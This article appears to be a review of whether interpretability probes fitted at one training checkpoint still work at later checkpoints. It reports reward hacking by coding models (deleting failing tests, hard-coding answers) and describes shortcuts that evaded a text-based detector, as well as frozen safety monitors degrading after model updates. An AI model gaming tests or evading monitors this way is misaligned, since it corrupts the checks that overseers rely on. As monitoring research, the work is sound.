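# Probe Transfer Across Training Checkpoints and the Meaning of Absent Interpretability Signals

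## Why a reading taken at one checkpoint may not hold at the next

Probe transfer means building a probe, a tool that reads a neural network's internal state, at one stage of training and applying it to a later version of the same network. Each version is saved as a checkpoint, a copy of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Interpretability researchers use probe transfer to track a property, such as deceptiveness or a habit of cheating, from one checkpoint to the next. Sometimes the probe gives a strong reading at the earlier checkpoint and none at the later one. The property may be gone, but a reading can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with the property.

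Suppose a company trains a language model to write programs and rewards it whenever a program passes a file of tests, which the model can edit. The model learns to delete failing tests, because this earns the same reward as fixing the bug. This is called reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the intended task. From recorded runs of this version, checkpoint A, the company's researchers fit a probe, a small classifier that separates tampering runs from honest ones using only the model's internal activations. They then make the test file read-only or penalize tampering, and train the model further to produce checkpoint B. The new model leaves the tests alone, and the unchanged probe gives every run a low score.

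In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 173,561 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, as it worked on programming-contest problems. A second model, GPT-5.4, checked most of the runs for shortcuts such as weakened tests or hard-coded answers. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further with reward only for passing the visible tests, shortcuts made up 82 to 91% of its passing solutions. To discourage this, they subtracted a multiple of a probe's score from the reward. With a multiple of 2 or 10, the share of shortcuts fell to between 1 and 5%, but with a multiple of 0.5 it stayed at 81%. Other researchers fix the environment instead. The coding environment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) has two known holes. A program can exit before any test runs, or it can recognise the test inputs and print the expected answers. The researchers use another version, with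 every hole closed, to train models that do not cheat.

### Activations, probes and dictionary features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, each activation has 4,096 numbers. One can picture an activation as a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction as an arrow in that space.

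A linear probe turns an activation *x* into a single number:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of weights as long as *x*, and *w* · *x* means multiplying each number in *x* by its weight and adding up the products. The offset *b* is a constant. If the score exceeds a threshold, often zero, the probe flags the run. To fit a probe, researchers collect activations labeled tampering or honest and use a standard method such as logistic regression to find the *w* and *b* that best separate the two groups. The difference of means takes less computation. Researchers average the activations from each group and subtract the honest average from the tampering average to get *w*, which points from the honest average toward the tampering average.

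Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with honest runs near (1, 1) and tampering runs near (3, 1). A probe with *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = −2 gives honest runs a score of about −1 and tampering runs a score of about +1. The second number does not affect the score. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that movement at right angles to *w* leaves the score unchanged.

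A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train, without labels, on many activations of the first. It learns a dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃, …, called dictionary features, and usually has far more of them than an activation has numbers. It rebuilds each activation as a sum, *x* ≈ *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, in which nearly all the strengths *f* are zero. Many features respond to inputs with a common theme, so a person can name them, and researchers then watch whether a named feature is active. They can also fit a probe on the feature strengths.

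Researchers use AUC to judge a probe without choosing a threshold. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank positives below negatives. On problems with editable tests, Jiang and colleagues reached 0.96 to 0.98 with probes applied to the model's activations as it wrote code. They compared tampering and honest runs on the same programming problem, so a probe could not do well just by detecting which problems make cheating more likely.

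Thresholds are more brittle. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests on four models. With a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in one collection, the probes caught only 19 to 34% of those in another, because the scores ran lower. The probes also ranked prompts less accurately, with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on the first collection. But anyone who counted only flags would have seen most of the signal disappear, even though the models hadn't changed.

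If the company applies its probe to checkpoint B with the *w* and *b* fitted on checkpoint A, it is using a frozen probe. A refitted probe has a new *w* and *b* fitted on checkpoint B's activations, which requires labelled runs from checkpoint B. Tsatsos treats the refitted probe as a ceiling, the best that such a classifier can do on the later model with the available data, and compares the frozen probe with it.

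### Behaviour, disposition and signal

A patch can change a model's behaviour, its disposition or its internal signal without changing the other two. Behaviour is what the model does in the recorded runs, such as deleting the test or leaving it alone. A disposition is a tendency to behave in some way in the right circumstances, and it can exist without showing, as a glass is fragile while it stands on the shelf. The internal signal is a number that a probe or a dictionary feature computes from the activations.

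Qwen3-8B's behaviour varied widely with the prompt and the test setup, even though its weights stayed fixed. On 125 problems with read-only tests, the model hard-coded or special-cased the visible answers in 22% of runs when the prompt told it that this would count as success. When Jiang and colleagues removed that permission, the rate on the same problems was 0.9%. When the tests were editable, the permission made little difference, and the model took shortcuts in 19.5% of runs without it, nearly always by editing the tests. Any disposition to take shortcuts that the weights carried was the same in all these runs. How often the model acted on it depended on whether it could edit the tests and how the prompt was worded.

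### Five explanations of a vanished signal

The low scores at checkpoint B fit at least five accounts of what happened, and more than one of them can hold at once.

Training may have removed the disposition. The company hopes this is true, but it is the hardest explanation to establish because it amounts to a claim about every circumstance the researchers did not try.

The information may have moved to another direction. In the two-number example, suppose that after the patch the tampering runs sit near (1, 3) instead of (3, 1), while the honest runs stay at (1, 1). The frozen probe now gives both groups −1. A refitted probe with *w* = (0, 1) and *b* = −2 separates them as well as the frozen probe did before the patch. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found a similar pattern in real models after fine-tuning (further training on new data). Frozen safety probes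 often lost accuracy, and newly trained ones recovered most of it.

The name for such a change, representational drift, comes from neuroscience. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (*Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, 2017) followed the same neurons in mice for a month and found that the cells carrying information about a maze task changed over weeks, while the mice kept performing the task almost perfectly. Rule, O'Leary and Harvey (*Causes and consequences of representational drift*, 2019) define drift as ongoing change in representations without obvious change in behaviour. Because the mice kept performing well, the neuroscientists could be confident that the information was still somewhere in the brain. A patched model's behaviour has changed too, so we can't draw the same conclusion about it.

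Alternatively, the information may still be there, but in a form the probe cannot detect. Training may have spread it thinly over many directions or layers, or encoded it in a pattern that no single weighted sum can isolate. Tsatsos names both as limits of a linear probe that reads one layer. Information can also be concentrated in a few tokens of a long run. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) noticed that readings along their hacking direction were especially volatile just before a coding agent turned to a hack, and they suspected that brief spikes were a better warning than a raised average. On problems with editable tests, Jiang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.981 for a probe that averaged the eight highest-scoring tokens and 0.961 for one that averaged all tokens. The gap is small in these short programs,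 where the shortcut takes up much of the code, but it could be much larger in a transcript of many thousands of tokens.

The test inputs may not evoke the disposition. If the company checks the probe at checkpoint B only on runs with a read-only test file, the model has nothing to tamper with, and checkpoint A might well have scored low on the same runs. Something similar happened with Qwen3-8B, without any patch. Jiang and colleagues applied their detectors to the 4,000 read-only runs that lacked the permission to cheat, and the detectors flagged about 1% of them. The same weights had cheated in a fifth of runs under the other prompt.

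Lastly, the probe may have measured only a correlate of the disposition, something that accompanied tampering at checkpoint A but no longer does. The choice of labels is a common cause. Jiang and colleagues fitted a second set of probes whose positive examples were successful exploits only, meaning shortcuts that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden set. On problems with editable tests, these probes detected successful exploits well (AUC 0.88 to 0.99), but their AUC for attempted shortcuts was 0.13 to 0.65, in most cases worse than guessing. Failed tampering had counted as a negative example during fitting, so the probes had probably learned to detect success. Such a probe would be useless in the running example, because no tampering succeeds once the test file is read-only, and a model that still tried to tamper in every run could get low scores throughout.

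In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both copies, then trained a classifier to tell which copy had produced a given activation. The classifier may detect reward hacking, or it may detect some other effect of the second data set, such as a style of answering. Its scores rose with the share of hacking examples in the training data, but we would expect that in either case. Its agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts is better evidence that it detects reward hacking. Measured against those verdicts on answers from models trained on mixtures of the two data sets, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

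A probe can also pick up on when a passage occurs in a transcript. Meek and colleagues used 103 transcripts of a coding agent, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. They computed one difference-of-means direction for passages in which the agent turned to a hack and another for passages in which it declined to. The two directions had a cosine of 0.35 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated), so they overlapped considerably, perhaps because both kinds of passage tend to come late, when the agent is about to act. A probe built on the hacking direction alone would have responded partly to the agent finishing its deliberation. Meek and colleagues scaled both directions to the same length and subtracted one from the other, which cancels the shared part.

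The clearest case of a correlate that stopped tracking cheating involves a detector that read the text of the code rather than the model's activations. Jiang and colleagues used a classifier based on word counts as the penalty in training. By step 240, its AUC on the model's own passing solutions had dropped from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating had returned, appearing in 46% of those solutions. The shortcuts were now largely free of comments, and the classifier scored 339 of 344 below 0.5. An activation probe not used in the training still flagged 96% of them. The penalty would have appeared to work if the word-count classifier had been the only instrument.

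### Few positive examples after a patch

A refitted probe would help a lot to distinguish information that has moved from information that is gone. But fitting one requires positive examples from checkpoint B, and the patch has removed nearly all of them. In one setting from Jiang and colleagues, a model trained without a penalty produced shortcuts that passed the visible tests in roughly 47 of every 100 attempts. After training with one of their most effective penalties, the rate was about one in 200. Collecting 100 positive examples would take some 210 attempts with the unpenalised model and more than 21,000 with the penalised one.

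Even without a patch, a change in circumstances can make examples of cheating scarce. Jiang and colleagues' first version of a read-only prompt produced no cheating in 160 runs. A larger pool of 4,000 runs contained 37 cases, all from 10 of the 125 problems, so a probe fitted to them could easily learn to recognize those problems instead of the cheating. They got enough examples by telling the model that hard-coded answers were acceptable, but cheating with permission may look different inside a model from cheating without it. For read-only tests, they could check this only on the same 37 cases, of which detectors fitted on runs with permission caught 70 to 87%. With editable tests, the model cheated without permission often enough to supply 593 cases, and the same detectors caught 76 to 96% of them.

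## Theory: how a signal can vanish while the information remains

A linear probe reduces thousands of activation values to a single score, so simple geometry explains much of how that score changes when training moves the activations. Suppose that at checkpoint A the probe's scores form two bell curves, one for tampering runs with a mean of +2 and one for honest runs with a mean of −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags 97.7% of the tampering runs (its recall, or sensitivity) and 2.3% of the honest ones.

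The same numbers give the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen tampering run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run. The tampering score minus the honest score averages 4 and has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two scores add. The AUC is therefore Φ(4/√2), or about 0.998, where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*. Tsatsos gives the general rule as AUC = Φ(*d*′/√2), where *d*′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

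### Shifts and changes of scale

Now suppose further training lowers every score by 3. Tampering runs then average −1 and honest runs −5. The probe flags only 15.9% of the tampering runs, but it ranks them above the honest runs as reliably as before, so the AUC stays at 0.998. Moving the threshold to −3 brings the recall back to 97.7%. Training causes this kind of shift whenever it adds the same vector *v* to every activation, because every score then changes by *w* · *v*.

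In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe's average score fell during fine-tuning for harmful and benign answers alike, until the harmful ones dropped below the fixed boundary. The probe stopped flagging them even though the two groups stayed separable. Scores can also shift upwards. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying models with updated versions. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no AUC changed by more than 0.0058. If the spread of the scores stays the same, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations accounts for this increase.

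A change of scale is harmless when the threshold is 0. If every score halves, the averages become +1 and −1 and the standard deviation becomes 0.5, but each run stays on the same side of the threshold. If the company had set the threshold at 1 to reduce false alarms, halving the scores would cut recall from 84% to 50%, and quartering them would cut it to 2.3%, while the AUC would stay at 0.998.

If the averages instead move closer together while the spread stays the same, changing the threshold cannot restore the lost separation. With averages of +0.5 and −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the AUC drops to 0.76 whatever the threshold. Shire and Kim describe experiments by Varshney on constructed scores that support this. A new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift, but less than half of the accuracy lost to a weakened signal.

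### Rotations

Training can also rotate the direction that separates the two classes. Suppose this direction rotates by an angle θ, the activations vary equally in all directions, and the point midway between the class averages stays on the probe's boundary. The frozen probe then measures only the part of the separation along its weights *w*, which is 4 cos θ. The table gives the results for the running example.

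| Change | Average score, tampering and honest | Tampering runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 and −2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| All scores fall by 3 | −1 and −5 | 15.9% | almost none | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 30° | +1.73 and −1.73 | 95.8% | 4.2% | 0.993 |
| Rotation by 60° | +1 and −1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 80° | +0.35 and −0.35 | 63.6% | 36.4% | 0.69 |

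A refitted probe would reach 0.998 in every row. A 30° rotation reduces the frozen probe's performance very little, because the cosine falls slowly at first, and the probe loses all ability to separate the classes only near 90°. Rotation also causes a different kind of failure from a shift in the probe's scores. At 80° the frozen probe still flags more than a third of the honest runs, so the company would notice frequent false alarms rather than a lack of alerts.

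A small rotation can still make a probe miss most positives if the activations lie far from the origin, because it can shift them a long way along *w*. Suppose the midpoint between the classes is 20 units from the origin, at right angles to *w*, and training rotates all the activations by 10° about the origin. The separation hardly changes, since cos 10° is 0.985. But the midpoint moves 20 × sin 10°, or about 3.5 units, along *w*. If it moves in the negative direction, recall falls to about 7%, although the AUC is 0.997.

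The cosine rule depends on equal variance in all directions, which real activations do not have. A probe whose weights point 30° away from the line between the class averages captures 87% of the separation, but it also picks up variation from a second direction that does not distinguish the classes. With the angle fixed at 30°, the AUC is 0.998 if the standard deviation along that second direction is 0.1, and 0.993 if it is 1, as in the table. The AUC falls to 0.92 at a standard deviation of 3 and to 0.82 at 5.

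The general formula replaces *d*′ with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = *w* · δ / √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*), and AUC = Φ(SNR/√2)

Here δ is the difference between the class averages, and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested how well the angle between two probes predicts transfer from one data set to another within the same model. The ordinary cosine explained as little as 6% of the variation in AUC. The Mahalanobis cosine, which gives more weight to directions in which the data vary more, explained at least 93% in every condition. However, computing it requires labelled examples from the new data, and it predicts transfer less well for probes built from a difference of means. Variance may also explain why the probes that Tsatsos moved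 to distilled models kept 88 to 98% of the available separation, when the angles alone predicted 82 to 86%.

Real training can combine all these changes with a loss of information. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on code, using probes that predicted which item in a prompt belonged to which name. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for the frozen probe and to 0.792 for probes refitted at each checkpoint. They conclude that the frozen probe became less compatible with the later checkpoints, but they decline to say how much of the drop in accuracy came from rotation and how much from missing information.

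### When no linear probe can read the property

Suppose the company collects enough labelled runs from checkpoint B, and a refitted linear probe does no better than guessing. If the data were adequate, we can conclude that no linear probe can detect tampering from that layer. Other kinds of probe might still detect it, and the model might still use the information.

A nonlinear probe can sometimes read information that a linear probe cannot. Suppose two activation numbers describe each run, with tampering runs near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and honest runs near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), and no weighted sum of the two numbers separates them. Their product does, since it is close to +1 for tampering runs and −1 for honest runs. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), Lee and Kondor treat linear probes as the simplest members of a family of polynomial probes. A probe of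 degree 2 can multiply activation numbers together, so it can separate the classes in this example. Lee and Kondor also prove that polynomials of limited degree are the only small families of scores that stay the same family after any shift, rotation or stretching of the activation space.

Work on linear concept erasure, which edits activations so that linear probes can no longer detect a chosen property, makes this distinction precise. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that linear probes are useless exactly when all classes have the same average activation. "Useless" means that, for every convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression, no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Under a convex loss, a linear probe's expected loss is at least as high as it would be if every run's activation equaled its class average. If the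 averages are the same, every run would then receive the same score, so the probe can do no better than a constant guess.

Their method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ)

The formula first subtracts the overall average μ from *x*. Multiplying by *W* then rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. The projection *P* picks out the part correlated with the label, *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original *x*. For a yes-or-no label, this removes at most one direction.

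*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the guarantee's limits. The guarantee holds on the data used to fit the eraser, but new data may differ. It also covers only linear predictors, so a probe that multiplies activation values together could still solve the four-cluster example, where the averages were equal from the start.

A linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5 even when its average is the same for both groups. Suppose honest runs always score 0, while tampering runs score +1 nine times in ten and −9 the other time. Both groups average 0, but a random tampering run outranks a random honest one 90% of the time. A logistic regression fitted to these scores would output a constant, which has an AUC of 0.5, so a refitted probe could miss a signal that the frozen probe still picks up.

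Information can also survive inside subgroups. Suppose that three quarters of tampering runs come from hard problems and three quarters of honest runs from easy ones. After erasure, honest runs might average −1 on hard problems and +1 on easy ones, while tampering runs average 0 and +2. Both classes then average 0.5 overall, so the guarantee holds, but tampering runs still average 1 point more than honest runs on each kind of problem. He and colleagues found this pattern in image models. On hospital chest X-rays, LEACE removed the overall signal for whether a patient had a chest tube, but the tube remained detectable within each diagnosis, so linear and nonlinear attacks still had to be tested within each diagnosis.

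### When no probe of any kind can read it

A claim that no possible probe can recover a property of the text is almost never strictly true. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard conditions, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The conditions include random starting weights, smooth activation functions and ordinary gradient descent. The result still holds after training, but quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision, can break it. In billions of comparisons across six language models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same activation.

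If a test was deleted earlier in a transcript, that fact can in principle be computed from the last activation at both checkpoint A and checkpoint B. The computation might require reconstructing the whole transcript and looking for the deletion, though. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the reconstruction has a single correct answer, but computing it efficiently is hard. Belrose and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, activations could hold information in encrypted form, which no practical probe could decode. They also conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe damages the activations unless it is done with detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

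The useful question for the company is therefore which probes succeed with a given amount of data and computation. A powerful probe's success may show only that the transcript is recoverable. The theorem also offers little help with dispositions because it concerns inputs, and knowing exactly which prompt a model received does not reveal what the model would do with it.

### When the model does not use the information

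A probe may also read information that does not influence the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions. They ranked a sparse autoencoder's features by how closely each matched the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly each affected the model's answer. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

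They then removed groups of features from the activations. Removing features that appeared in both rankings flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large groups that appeared only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. An update that altered only the probe-only features could therefore change the probe's score substantially while barely changing the model's behaviour.

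A model can also rely on information that probes recover poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments that swapped activations between inputs in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the tokens covering the objects changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A weak probe reading there would have been a poor reason to call the information unimportant. At the final layer, probes read the count well from the object tokens, but swapping them no longer changed the answer.

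Erasing information tests more directly whether a model uses it. Belrose and colleagues erased linear information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, at every layer of several language models. LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, but stayed at 0.69 when they erased randomly chosen directions instead. The model evidently relied on the part-of-speech information, or on something the procedure removed along with it.

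A model that gives the wrong answer may still carry the right one internally. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on the final layer using trials where the model had chosen the wrong value. The probe recovered the correct value in 74% of them, against a chance level of about 2%. Ravulapalli and Chadha show with a small example how this can happen without any loss of information. A label *Z* is 0 or 1, and the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of *Z* − 2. The score for answer 1 is therefore −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0. The correct label can still be read from that score, and adding 1.5 to it would make the model right every time.

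### Hidden, Not Deleted: suppression in a toy model

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a network in which a hidden signal of this kind arises through training. Their model is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The input has 16 features. Each is present with probability 0.1, at a strength between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise 0. The encoder *E* compresses the 16 numbers into 4, and the decoder *U* and biases *b* rebuild them:

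*h* = *Ex*, and *x̂* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*)

ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Because 16 features share 4 dimensions, they have to overlap. In the central experiments, two features, A and B, push the activations in exactly opposite directions.

After training the model to rebuild its inputs, Samanta and colleagues trained it for another 5,000 steps to suppress its output for B. They kept the original objective and added a penalty on the square of B's output. They froze the encoder, so the activations *h* could not change, and trained only the decoder and the biases. Across 100 such models, B's output had an AUC of 0.505 for detecting whether B was present, so from the output alone, the models appeared to have lost the information about B.

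They then restored only the bias for B's output to its value from before the suppression, and the AUC rose to 0.815. With a threshold set to give about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. The signal had disappeared because suppression pushed B's raw score below zero, and ReLU turns negative scores into zero. In all 100 models, the presence of B still raised the raw score, and restoring the bias brought part of that signal back above zero.

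The recovery was incomplete, and in this model some of the loss was unavoidable from the start. Because A and B cancel each other, an input with A at 0.3 has the same encoding as an input with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no decoder can give the right value of B for both. In a companion set of 30 models, the AUC was 0.853 before suppression and 0.820 after the bias was restored. Because the encoder had not changed, restoring the decoder weights for B as well necessarily returned the AUC to 0.853.

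#### A false recovery

Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing ReLU with the absolute value of the raw score, which turns a large negative number into a large positive one. The replacement seemed to work when judged only on inputs that contained B, where it cut the mean squared error from 0.397 to 0.229, almost as far as the restored bias did (0.223).

Taking the absolute value of the raw score failed on inputs without B. Suppose B adds its strength to the raw score, A subtracts its strength, and the bias is −1. An input with B alone at 0.5 then has a raw score of −0.5, one with A alone at 0.5 has −1.5, and an empty input has −1. The absolute values are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, so the output is lowest for the input that contains B. In the actual models, the AUC was 0.159, much worse than guessing, and the average output for an empty input was 0.766. Samanta and colleagues conclude that a test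 of recovery has to include inputs without the target, since almost any change that makes an output larger will look like recovery on inputs that contain the target.

#### When the encoder can change

The results so far depend on a fixed encoder, which preserves the internal information by design. When Samanta and colleagues instead let the encoder learn at the same rate as the decoder during suppression, the length of B's direction in the encoder shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias now gave an AUC of only 0.501, and a linear probe fitted to the activations *h* fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Anyone relying on the refitted linear probe would have concluded that B was gone.

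However, boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules and can pick up nonlinear patterns, still detected B after suppression, though their AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.722. When Samanta and colleagues added random noise equal to 10% of the activations' typical size before suppression, the AUC fell to 0.502, about chance level. Information can therefore remain in a form too faint to survive small disturbances, and one could reasonably doubt that a model would use it.

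They also found that B could fade when training put no direct pressure on its output. Starting again from the models suppressed with a fixed encoder, they trained only the other 15 outputs and let the encoder learn. B's direction shrank to 0.0025, and the linear probe ended at 0.508. When they removed B from the training inputs, its direction kept its full length and the probe reached 0.702. They attribute this to interference. Because B occurs independently of the other features, any overlap with them only adds error to their reconstructions, and training reduces that error by shrinking B. A signal can therefore weaken because the model is getting better at representing other features.

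Even when the encoder is held fixed, restoring one bias does not always bring a signal back. With an extra trainable layer between the encoder and the output, restoring the bias raised the AUC only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. With GELU, a smooth activation function, in place of ReLU, the typical size of B's output fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but its AUC was still 0.851. The output could still rank inputs despite its small size, much like a probe whose scores have shrunk towards zero.

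The study also compared suppression with LEACE on the same 30 models. LEACE reduced B's AUC to 0.502 but more than doubled the error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440, because A and B lie on the same axis. Suppressing B at the output left the error on A unchanged. When features overlap, hiding one can therefore harm a network's performance less than erasing it.

This is a toy model with 16 artificial features, and Samanta and colleagues state that their study does not establish that unlearning, meaning training to remove knowledge, follows the same dynamics in language models. They also ran a small test on a tiny transformer, the type of network behind language models, where raising an output bias increased the probability of a suppressed token from 0.0031 to 0.0035. They do not count this as evidence of recovery, because raising a token's bias always raises its probability.

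## Benchmarks: probes kept fixed while the model is updated

Samanta and colleagues set out to suppress a feature, and unsurprisingly its signal faded. Most updates to a working model, such as compressing the weights to save memory or fine-tuning on new data, are not meant to disturb the probes. In 2026 several researchers measured how often such updates disturb them anyway.

### Routine updates to chat models

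Duan fitted linear probes on two open-weight chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and then kept the probes fixed. The probes served as four monitors. One detected harmful requests and another personal data in prompts. The refusal monitor separated dangerous requests from safe ones that only sound dangerous, using the public prompt set XSTest. The fourth separated high-stakes from low-stakes situations, using prompts Duan built from templates. Each probe used the activation at the last prompt token from one of six layers. Duan fitted each probe five times on different subsamples of the training prompts.

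Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction, called an adapter, to add to them. Duan trained three adapters: one on general instructions, one on refusing unsafe requests, and one on rewriting text to remove personal data. Duan tested each as a separate add-on and again after merging it into the weights. For the last update, QLoRA, Duan trained a safety adapter on top of a model already quantized to four bits.

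A cell in this benchmark is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample. Duan scored 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells, because some quantized versions of Gemma were not publicly available. Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as an AUC loss of at least 0.05, and a failed probe as one with an AUC below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failed probes |
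|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantization | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage must come from the change in the weights. Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to keep a model's outputs the same, and it evidently kept most of the activations in place too.

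These percentages are less precise than they look, because cells that share an adapter tend to fail together and the 240 QLoRA cells come from only two adapters, one per model. Duan did check that the results did not depend on one unlucky training run. Three safety adapters trained with different random seeds gave median changes in AUC within 0.024 of one another.

The monitors differed even more than the fine-tuning methods did. The last column of the table below roughly estimates the share of *d*′, the distance between the two classes, that remained, by converting Duan's median AUCs over all the updates back into *d*′.

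| Monitor | Median AUC before update | Median change | Large drops | Failed probes | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% | about 68% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% | about 88% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% | about 88% |
| Refusal (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% | about 92% |

A probe whose AUC starts near 1 can lose considerable separation before its AUC drops noticeably. If every probe had kept 88% of its separation, AUC would have fallen by less than 0.01 for refusal and by about 0.03 for personal data. It actually fell by nearly three times that for personal data, so initial quality explains only part of the difference. Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow, surface-level property, which may be encoded in low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. Two of the seven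 fine-tuned versions were also trained to rewrite text containing personal data. But three of the seven were trained to refuse unsafe requests, and the refusal probes barely degraded.

Small drops in AUC also came with larger drops in performance at the settings a company would use. For the high-stakes monitor, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, while recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points.

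Duan then fitted new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. So in most cases the updated model still encoded the information linearly, but the frozen probe no longer matched that encoding. In a 12-cell comparison, AUC fell more for probes applied to the model's response (0.082) than for probes applied to the prompt (0.030).

A company with hundreds of probes might want to know which to recheck first. Duan trained statistical models to predict the size of each drop from facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the layer, the monitor, the planned update and how far apart the classes were. On a kind of update absent from the training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual drops, against 0.58 for the best simple table of past averages. The improvement over such tables was much smaller when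 Duan held out one of the two language models. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide what to test first, then running the tests.

All four monitors detect a property of the prompt, which stays the same when the model is updated. Updating the model does not change whether a message contains a phone number, and a model that still understands the message will probably represent that fact somewhere. But an update can change whether a model is disposed to cheat, as well as how it encodes that disposition. The 98% figure is therefore good evidence about properties of the prompt but little evidence about dispositions of the model.

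### Distilled and instruction-tuned successors

Tsatsos found far less damage after much heavier training. For each of four base models (models trained only to continue text), Tsatsos fitted a probe on XSTest, in which safe prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" contain the same alarming words as unsafe ones. Tsatsos then applied the probe to the developer's own chat version of the base model and to a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek had made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its stronger R1 model.

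The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° between base model and successor. The frozen probe's AUC started at 0.88 to 0.93 and changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, which Tsatsos did not use for fitting, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. Under distillation, the direction rotated by 30° to 35°, but AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.010, about what noise would produce. Tsatsos warns that the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the reported intervals, because the eight test splits share most of their training prompts.

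Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by amounts comparable to the rotation of the harmfulness direction. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the harmfulness direction in all four families.

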